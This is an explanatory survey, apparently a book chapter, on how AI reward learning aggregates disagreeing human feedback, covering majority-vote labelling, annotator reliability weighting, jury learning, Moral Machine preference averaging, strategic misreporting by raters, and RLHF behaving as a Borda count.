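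An agent can also learn from people's own words before it has any options to compare. Before their large survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each country to judge sets of replies to 10 requests. Participants could describe a better reply if none was suitable, and they wrote their ideal replies to four more requests. The researchers used these answers to decide which values the large survey should focus on. An agent could do the same whenever many people reject all its options. It would still need to consider less common suggestions, because a preference held by 1% of people would come up only about twice among 200 participants.

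## Hate-speech labels and disagreement treated as error

Even when an agent offers varied options and lets people explain themselves, its response model can treat an unusual answer as a mistake. This happens most easily when several people label the same item. For example, developers training a hate-speech filter often pay three people to label each post and keep the majority label.

This practice makes sense if each post has one correct label, which each annotator reports with some chance of error. Suppose annotators choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and larger panels are right more often.

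Annotators may also disagree because they have different standards for what counts as hateful. Suppose every annotator is careful and 30% of them consider a post hateful. The majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call the post hateful 22% of the time, and the majority of nine only 10% of the time. In this case, a larger panel makes the minority's view less likely to become the label.

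### What majority labels discard in HateXplain

HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined where the crowdworkers disagreed and how the disagreement affects models trained on the labels.

The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) the dispute was only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The paper presents this as 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, but the figure covers only the test set. If disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, each pair would account for a third, so disputes between hateful and offensive are moderately overrepresented.

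Disagreement was most common for posts that the majority called offensive (67.9%), followed by hateful posts (50.5%) and normal ones (35.5%). Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for hate. However, careless labelling could produce the same pattern, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and annotators can depart from it in either direction.

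The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the proportions, such as two thirds hateful and one third offensive. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged these outputs to classify a new post. The table shows how often each version matched the majority label:

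| | Majority labels | Proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with full agreement | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts, majority "hateful" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed posts, majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

All three versions did at least 22 points worse on disputed posts. Part of this drop reflects disagreement over the labels rather than model error, because the models are scored against the majority label. When annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random would match that label only 67% of the time, compared with 100% when all three agree.

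On disputed posts, the first version matched the majority 58% of the time and a dissenting annotator 29% of the time. The remaining 13% or so of its predictions matched nobody. (The paper's text puts agreement with the majority at roughly 70%, which doesn't fit its own accuracy figures.) When this version misclassified posts on the hateful–offensive boundary, its confidence still averaged 71%. Nothing in its training had shown that people disagreed about such posts. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would miss many of these errors.

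The version that modelled annotators separately was only 49.5% confident in its errors at the boundary, but averaging outputs that disagree automatically lowers confidence. It also lost accuracy on only one label. The reported figures imply that it was about 71% accurate on disputed posts that most annotators called normal, compared with 57% for the first version. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can wash out minority views learned by the separate outputs. The result is weak evidence against modelling people separately, because this version averaged the separate outputs before classifying each post.

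They also tested whether the boundary disputes came from misreading. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

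People who disagreed were therefore mostly looking at the same evidence, which is evidence against misreading as the cause of their disagreement. It is weaker evidence against carelessness, because even a hurried annotator will highlight the one obvious slur in a short post. The researchers acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate annotators' different thresholds from noise. They also used only one dataset and one type of model, and they describe the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

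Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that developers ask annotators to rate harm on a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5. They also suggest recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target and giving them fair pay and mental-health support. A scale would record smaller differences of opinion, but a platform would still have to choose a cut-off for removing posts.

### Reliability weighting

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, while reliability weighting gives more influence to those who seem more accurate. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a provisional consensus and measures how often each annotator departs from it. It then recalculates the consensus with more weight on the annotators who rarely disagree with it, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

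For a yes-or-no question, a simplified version gives each annotator the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions on which the annotator agrees with the consensus. This is the best way to combine votes if a correct answer exists, both answers are equally likely beforehand, errors are independent, and p measures the annotator's accuracy.

Suppose seven of ten annotators agree with the consensus 90% of the time and the other three agree 60% of the time. The seven get a weight of 2.20 each and the three get 0.41 each. The three cast 30% of the votes but have about 7% of the total weight.

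With equal votes, the three could decide a question on which the seven split four to three. With these weights, they can never change the result, because even then the extra person on the larger side counts for 2.20 and the three together count for only 1.22. The seven alone therefore determine the consensus, and the next round measures how closely the three agree with the seven. If their agreement falls below 50%, their weight becomes negative, and the rule counts a "yes" from them as evidence for "no".

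Annotators with the same p may depart from the consensus for different reasons. One might guess on 80% of posts and agree with the consensus on the rest. Half the guesses would match the consensus by luck, so p would be 60%. Another might read every post carefully but disagree with the consensus whenever people use a slur for their own group. If these are 40% of the posts, p is again 60%. Both annotators get a weight of 0.41, although the second may know more about these posts than anyone else on the panel.

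Dawid and Skene's full method estimates separate error rates for each label, but it still treats disagreement as error. If someone regularly answers "offensive" when the consensus is "hateful", the method can count that person's "offensive" as evidence for "hateful", so a dissenting answer ends up supporting the majority.

Comparing annotators with each other would help distinguish carelessness from dissent. Two of the careless annotators would agree on only 52% of questions, while two dissenters with the same view would agree on all of them. The standard method doesn't use this pattern because it assumes that errors are independent. Checking for it also requires pairs of people who have labelled many of the same posts, which may be rare when each post gets only three labels.

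### Evidence that annotators are not equally reliable

Counting everyone equally can also distort the result. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts to an AI from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. They called people inconsistent if the theme made little difference.

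The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Pooling the two halves therefore makes prompts look less harmful than the consistent half considers them. Pooling would do little damage if inconsistent ratings were just random error around the same average, because the two halves would then have similar averages. The abstract says that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts the average by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half as much.

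Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering also reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also don't report how many verdicts change when the five are drawn from a random half of annotators, which would probably change some verdicts on prompts with ratings close to 50.

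Filtering could correct a bias or introduce one, depending on what the measure of inconsistency captures. It compares a person's ratings of different questions within a theme, rather than two answers to the same question. Someone who considers a general question about hacking harmless but step-by-step instructions dangerous may therefore look inconsistent. If such people are also more permissive, removing them would discard a minority's considered view, though probably not a demographic group, since demographic and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

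### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that estimates people's reliability can also use those estimates to decide whom to question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* shows that asking a less reliable person is often more informative than asking the most reliable one. Given each person's reliability (β in the Bradley–Terry model), its method selects the person whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the reward estimate.

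How often a person mistakenly picks the worse option indicates how much better the other option is. With β = 5, a person chooses the better option more than 99% of the time whether it is worth 1 more or 3 more, so a few choices can't distinguish the two cases. With β = 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more.

The researchers simulated 21 people with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Over 100 questions, the method learned more accurately than asking people at random or always asking the person with the highest β. It first asked reliable people, to learn which features were good or bad, and then less reliable ones, to learn how good or bad those features were.

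However, everyone in the simulation had the same tastes. The researchers leave it to future work to study people who disagree about which restaurants are best. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* also assumes that everyone has the same values. It notes that three influential RLHF papers treated all feedback as if it came from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

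If tastes differ, an agent that assumes they are the same will misjudge people who disagree with the majority. Suppose most people like spicy food and one person reliably chooses the milder restaurant. Since β can't be negative in this model, the value that best fits this person's choices is 0, which describes someone who answers at random. The agent would conclude that it can't learn anything from this person's answers. If it then stops asking, it won't collect the answers that could correct the mistake.

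### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question measures an annotator's noise without using the consensus. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability a, independently each time. The chance that two answers match is

a² + (1 − a)²

For the careless annotator above, a is 0.6 and answers to a repeated question match 52% of the time, while the careful dissenter's always match. Twenty repeated questions would usually distinguish the two, although both agree with the consensus 60% of the time.

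Ghafouri and colleagues found such repeats in PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot, 4 reflected confusion or inattention, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement. They also cover only people who had contradicted themselves, so they don't show how common such answers are among all ratings.

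In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, but some prompts made the same request in different words. When one person rated two such prompts, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. An agent that saw only the second rating might have mistaken it for an unusually permissive view.

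For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat so that people are less likely to answer from memory. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is easy for someone who rates 2,000 items but not for a member of the public who answers ten questions.

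The agent can also misinterpret consistent answers. Two people can each answer consistently while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. And people with real preferences can be inconsistent, as the kidney-allocation participants were from day to day. If second-language speakers make more mistakes, excluding inconsistent people would reduce that group's influence. The agent would do better to use the repeats to estimate each person's β, then ask the less consistent people more questions.

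### Jury learning

Another remedy is to predict each annotator's answer separately and decide openly whose answers should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

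The system combines a language model with the kind of algorithm that recommends films. It learns numerical descriptions of each comment, each annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, and uses them to predict how an annotator would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies traits such as gender, ethnicity and politics for the seats on a jury of, say, 12 people. The system draws 100 matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of those averages.

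Gordon and colleagues compared a standard model, which makes one prediction for everybody, with individual ratings and found that it was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding people's group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from modeling differences between people in the same group. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning, the model with both additions, reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap between the two groups.

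Predicting each person's ratings separately can also help distinguish dissent from noise. A settled view makes someone's ratings of new comments easier to predict, while random mistakes don't. The test is imperfect because lazy habits, such as always choosing the middle of the scale, are predictable too.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard model's. Annotators also disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed. But the jury system differed from the standard model both in whose opinions it counted and in how accurately it predicted each person's ratings. Comparing the moderators' juries with one that had the same make-up as the dataset would have shown how much of the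 13.6% came from the moderators' choices.

The method needs information about each annotator, which HateXplain lacks and which people may not want to disclose. It also can't represent groups that barely appear in the data. One part of the analysis had only 54 annotators who were conservative Hispanic men, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats the moderators requested because too few people in the dataset had the right combination of traits.

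The jury still needs a rule for combining its members' judgments. If jurors vote yes or no and the seats match the population, a 30% minority gets about four of the 12 seats and can be outvoted whenever the other eight agree. Averaging ratings gives strong objections more influence. If four jurors rate a comment 3 and eight rate it 0, the average is 1, which counts as toxic. A developer can also give a group extra seats on topics that affect it, or leave it out. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that the people affected can challenge it.

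## The Moral Machine and the averaging of moral preferences

A jury averages its members' ratings of one comment at a time. An agent could instead average the preferences behind people's answers and apply the result to cases nobody has judged. Researchers proposed doing this for self-driving cars, using answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a car should save in an accident.

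### The experiment and its participants

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a car could not avoid killing someone, and the participant chose between two outcomes. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

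The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so they spared the older characters in roughly a quarter of the choices between young and old. That figure alone can't show whether a quarter of people consistently favour the old or most people do so occasionally.

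Visitors found the website themselves, so this sample was also self-selected. Awad and colleagues think the sample resembles the internet users who are interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, the number of participants ranged from 101 to 448,125. An average that counts every visitor equally therefore gives the country with the most participants over 4,000 times the influence of the one with the fewest.

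About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any preference. Countries differed more in the strength of their preferences. For example, the preference for saving the young was weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in a mainly Latin American one.

### From answers to a single vector

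*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors helped write *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which proposes using the data to automate decisions. A self-driving car would consult people's preferences only when it could not technically avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

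The method describes each outcome as a list of numbers, x, such as how many pedestrians and passengers would die. Each person has a matching list of weights, θ (theta), called a preference vector. An outcome's score for that person is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Two people might both give deaths a negative weight, while only one gives pedestrian deaths an additional negative weight. The system estimates each person's θ from their choices, averages these vectors across the population, and picks the outcome that scores highest under the average.

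Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. This is an average of 14 per person, fewer than the few dozen they suggest collecting, so many of the individual vectors must be rough estimates. Averaging the vectors of over a million people removes much of this random error, but it also combines the preferences of people who disagree.

The last step of the proposal is a vote, but it doesn't restore dissenters' influence because the averaging has already determined the result. The voters are simulated from the averaged model, which gives each outcome one typical value and treats differences between people as random variation around it. The researchers proved that, in this model, the outcome with the highest typical value wins or ties for first under all the common voting rules they considered, including the Borda count, which awards points by rank.

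### Why the minority wins less than its share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does to a minority group. In its model, a minority makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within a group has the same preference vector. All vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights. The angle between the two groups' vectors is φ.

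The model draws dilemmas at random, with every direction in the feature space equally likely. The groups then disagree about a fraction φ/180° of the dilemmas, which is half of them at 90° and all of them at 180°.

To find out who wins these disputes, place the majority's vector at (1, 0) and the minority's at (cos φ, sin φ). With honest answers, the weighted average is

((1 − α) + α cos φ, α sin φ)

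This points away from the majority's vector by an angle ψ (psi), where

tan ψ = α sin φ / ((1 − α) + α cos φ)

The car's choice therefore differs from the majority's in a fraction ψ/180° of all dilemmas. The car's vector lies between those of the two groups, so whenever its choice differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's. The two groups disagree in a fraction φ/180° of all dilemmas, so the minority wins a share ψ/φ of these disputes. An appendix to the extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) derives the same ratio.

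With a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All decisions the minority opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 24% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 53% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 73% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share falls as the angle between the two groups' preference vectors grows. In each dispute, averaging favors the outcome preferred by the group with the larger total difference in scores. Since the majority makes up 70% of the population, the minority wins only if its scores for the two outcomes differ by at least 0.7/0.3 (about 2.3) times as much as the majority's. When the vectors are almost opposite, the majority rejects an outcome about as strongly as the minority prefers it, so the minority rarely reaches this threshold, and at 180°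 it never does.

Self-selection makes this worse. Suppose the minority in the hypothetical town had a vector at 90° to the majority's. The minority would win 16% of disputes if everyone answered, but only 6% when it supplied 9% of the answers, as it did in those the agent received.

Even when everyone answers, averaging does not give each group influence in proportion to its size. But it always picks the outcome with the highest total score, so an agent that aims to maximise the sum of people's payoffs would make the same choices if vectors of equal length correctly represent how much each person cares. Averaging is also better for the minority than a majority vote on each dilemma, which the minority would always lose.

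### What happens when people misreport

The minority does much worse if people can misrepresent their preferences. Feffer and colleagues treat the two groups as players in a game. Each group reports a preference vector, which may be false, and tries to bring the average as close as possible to its true vector.

If the majority answers honestly, a minority of 30% can turn the average at most 25.4° away from what the majority wants. When the two groups' true preferences are 150° apart, this raises the share of disputes the minority wins from 13% to 17%. But the majority can cancel any false report by adjusting its own. The minority's report has a weight of 0.3 and the majority's has 0.7. If the minority pulls at right angles to what the majority wants, the majority can lean 25.4° the other way, which cancels the sideways pull and leaves the average pointing exactly where the majority wanted.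 The larger group can always do this, because the smaller group can pull sideways by at most 0.3, while the larger group can pull by up to 0.7.

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group settles on one report and neither can gain by changing it. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority could gain by changing its report. So in every such equilibrium, the average equals the majority's true vector, and the majority wins every dispute.

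An equilibrium exists if the true angle is below about 155° for a 30% minority, or below about 125° for a 45% minority. Beyond these limits, at least one group can always gain by changing its report, so the reports never settle.

False reports also distort the agent's picture of the population. With a 30% minority, the two groups' reported vectors in equilibrium are about 115° apart, whatever the angle between their true vectors. Groups that actually disagree on 17% of dilemmas would seem to disagree on 64%. The car would still act as the majority wished, but anyone who used the reports to look for common ground would find much less than there is.

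Feffer and colleagues sketch an argument that people needn't coordinate to produce these results, as long as they know the direction of the average and the size of each group. The Moral Machine gave visitors part of this information by showing them, after each session, how much each factor mattered in their choices compared with the average of everyone else's. They could then play again. But one false report among 1.3 million barely moves the average, and the accidents were imaginary, so few visitors had much reason to lie. Organised campaigns and systems with only a handful of raters are a more realistic worry.

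### Robots that learn from what people do

People can also mislead an agent that learns by watching them. In the multi-principal assistance games that Fickinger and colleagues study, the robot serves the whole group, but each person cares only about their own payoff and may therefore act in a way that teaches the robot something false.

In one simulation, two people each showed a robot a route through a small grid, and the robot inferred a single set of goals from both routes. The first person valued two features of the grid. When the second person valued one of the same features, the first did best by showing the route they really preferred. When the second valued only a third feature, the first could do better by showing a misleading route that offset the second's influence on what the robot learned.

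A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what designers can do about this. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to robots whose later actions matter much more to people than the demonstrations themselves. Designers may want a rule for the robot that gives each person a best strategy whatever the others do. If such a rule involves no chance, either one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible. If it can involve chance, it must be a lottery over rules that are nearly as restrictive.

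However, someone who misleads a robot by operating it badly has to live with the results during the demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this reduces the incentive to lie, more so when people give many demonstrations and the robot acts alone only a few times. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not have to live with the results of their answers, but a PRISM participant who overrated a bad reply would have had to keep talking to the model that wrote it.

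### Strategic raters in RLHF

The same problem arises when developers train language models on ratings from people who disagree. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model but can answer as if they had different preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this.

A rater can gain by lying, as an example from one of their proofs shows. Suppose one rater cares only about humour and another only about detail. Reply A scores 0.5 on each, while reply B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. With honest answers, A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so the agent picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the agent picks B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses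 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated in this way. For one of them, they construct a case in which a single dishonest rater makes the result almost worthless to the group. The rater exaggerates about a feature nobody cares about, which shifts the model's behaviour on features people do care about.

Preventing all manipulation can also make the outcome much worse. With k raters, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. The proof uses Gibbard's result and considers two kinds of method. The first follows one fixed rater, which works badly when everyone else wants the opposite. The second chooses between two fixed options, which works badly when both are nearly worthless. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and following one rater would do no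 harm if all the raters agreed.

### Medians

Designers can avoid the worst case by making assumptions about what people want. Suppose five people want a room at 18, 19, 20, 22 and 24 degrees. If the thermostat uses the average, 20.6, the person who wants 24 can raise the setting to 21.8 by asking for 30. If it uses the median, 20, asking for 30 doesn't change the setting.

Preference vectors have many weights, so their median can be defined in more than one way. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues cite proofs that no individual can gain by lying under this rule, though a group acting together can. Under the geometric median, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, even an individual can gain by lying.

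But even when everyone tells the truth, the coordinate-wise median is worse for a minority than averaging. If 70% of people have the same vector, the median of every weight is the majority's. When the minority's vector is at 90° to the majority's, the minority wins 26% of disputes under averaging and none under the median.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same median in their method. They estimate each rater's weights separately, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. They then choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable median consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions each rater answers.

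This guarantee requires that the agent can vary every feature independently of the others. A chatbot often can't, since a more detailed reply is usually longer. The researchers also prove that, with enough raters and enough answers from each, the result approaches the best possible total. That proof assumes the median moves close to the average as raters are added. This assumption fails in a population split 70 to 30, because the median stays on the majority's vector however many people take part. The method can therefore ignore an honest minority, even though it protects the group from a dishonest rater.

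### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's vector. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked, and then the agent follows that report alone. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, however far apart the groups are.

Feffer and colleagues list several objections from earlier work, including that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen. In a separate summary, Feffer (2023) adds that people may not want to be at the mercy of a stranger. The outcome also depends on how often the agent draws a new person. If it draws once and programs every car with that person's preferences, the minority has a 30% chance of winning all the disputes and a 70% chance of winning none. If it draws again for each accident, the minority wins about 30% of the disputes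 over time, but nobody can predict what a particular car will do.

The method also ignores how much people care. When a 30% minority has preferences at 90° to the majority's, the method achieves only 76% of the gain in total score that honest averaging achieves over random choice, while always following the majority achieves 92%. With 14 comparisons per person, the chosen vector might also mostly reflect noise that averaging over a million people would have smoothed out.

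### Groups that are not uniform

People within real groups disagree. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups to make the mechanism clear, and that the problems don't simply disappear when preferences vary within a group. But this variation can change who gains, because opposing preference vectors partly cancel.

Averaging favours united groups as well as large ones. If a 70% majority is so divided that its average vector is half as long as one person's, its weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35, while a united minority keeps its weight of 0.3. If the two groups' average vectors are at 90°, the minority then wins 45% of the dilemmas on which the groups disagree, more than its 30% share of the population. If instead the minority is divided to the same degree and the majority is united, the minority wins only 13%.

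The Moral Machine's results suggest that honest averaging may disadvantage demographic minorities only slightly, since no trait reversed a preference and the angles between groups are probably small. At an angle of 30°, a 30% minority would win 29.6% of disputes. People who disagree with the majority about most dilemmas have the most to lose, whatever their age, gender or income. A designer who compared only demographic groups could easily miss them.

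## Language models trained on pooled comparisons

The proposal for self-driving cars estimated each person's preferences separately before averaging them. Developers who use RLHF usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset instead, and fit a single reward model without accounting for who made which choice. When people disagree, the dataset contains contradictory choices between the same replies. The reward model still gives those replies a single order, so fitting it implicitly applies a rule for aggregating people's preferences.

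### Pooling as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, an option's average win rate against the others. When everyone ranks all the options, this gives the same order as the election rule that awards points by rank.

Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the reply they rank higher. The win rates are then:

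| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most people like A best, and it beats each of the others 60–40. But B has the higher average win rate, so the reward model gives B the highest score and RLHF trains the language model to write B.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula gives each reply a single score. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so replies with more total wins get higher scores. In the example, with β = 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that people choose B over A 58% of the time, when only 40% do. The predicted win rate of B over C offsets this error,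 because it is 82% instead of the actual 100%.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real reward models are neural networks, so what they learn about one reply also affects how they score similar ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) also notes that RLHF has no fixed list of candidates, because the language model's replies change as it trains. The Borda result therefore explains the direction in which pooling tends to bias a model, but it can't predict exactly what a particular chatbot will learn.

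### When the majority wins and when it loses

Critics often say that RLHF follows the majority and ignores everyone else, and in some cases it does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college and asks them whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 0.12 but lose 80% of the comparisons.

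With only two options and consistent answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With three or more, a minority can win, as the 40% did above. They won because the options included C, which everyone considers worse than B. Without C, A would beat B 60–40. If the options also included a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranked just below A, A would win again, with an average of 0.73 to B's 0.60. An and Du list this sensitivity to near-copies among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. An agent that writes its own options can therefore change the winner without anyone changing their mind. For example, a language model that mostly writes one kind of reply supplies many near-copies of that kind.

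Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. If someone puts an option last, its percentile is the same whether they find it slightly worse than the others or unbearable. When a person finds most options middling, percentiles change quickly with utility in the middle of the range and slowly at the ends, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the students who need the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

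The reward model does rank options by average utility under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option. Random mistakes often meet this condition, but disagreement concentrated on a few options, such as information about grants, does not. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues, who found that pooled RLHF differs from a method based on people's average choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary.

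Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always choose what they prefer, any fixed procedure for turning pooled comparisons into scores will get the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited data. Fitting people's ratings of each option instead would recover the averages if everyone's ratings measured utility on the same scale. Under the Borda count, as under averaging, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the three-reply example, the majority could get A by claiming to like C more than B.

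### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying, or a passing mood. They propose distributional preference learning, a reward model that can reveal when hidden context matters.

This model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler of two versions, the scores of reply x follow a normal distribution with mean μx and standard deviation σx. The chance that someone chooses x over y is

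P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a reply beats excellent replies about half the time and also loses to poor ones about half the time. No single score can explain this pattern, but a wide distribution can. The second, "categorical" version learns the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't make these distributions narrower if people really disagree.

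To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = V / (V + S)

V is the variance of the replies' mean scores, and S is the average variance within each reply's distribution. An r² of 1 means the reply alone determines its score. The lower the r², the more the scores depend on hidden context.

They first tried the method on artificial data where the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Option 1 therefore had the highest average utility, but its win rate under the Borda formula was only 0.55, compared with 0.9 for an option just below 0.8. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count. The new model gave the options above 0.8 wide distributions, which correctly showed where the coin flip mattered.

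The main test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion behind each choice. The r² of the simpler version was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but 0.53 for the two combined. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

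The method therefore detected the mixture without any information about it. However, r² was 0.53 for the mixed dataset in one version and for the unmixed dataset in the other, so a developer can't judge a dataset by its r² without a baseline. Careless answers also lower r², so the measure can't distinguish disagreement from noise. The experiment mixed two criteria in equal parts and didn't test smaller groups. A group that supplied 5% of the comparisons would probably lower r² much less.

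Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, known as jailbreaks, and paired a safe reply to each with a harmful one. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two harmless replies was more helpful. The cautious versions judged each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean:

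| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
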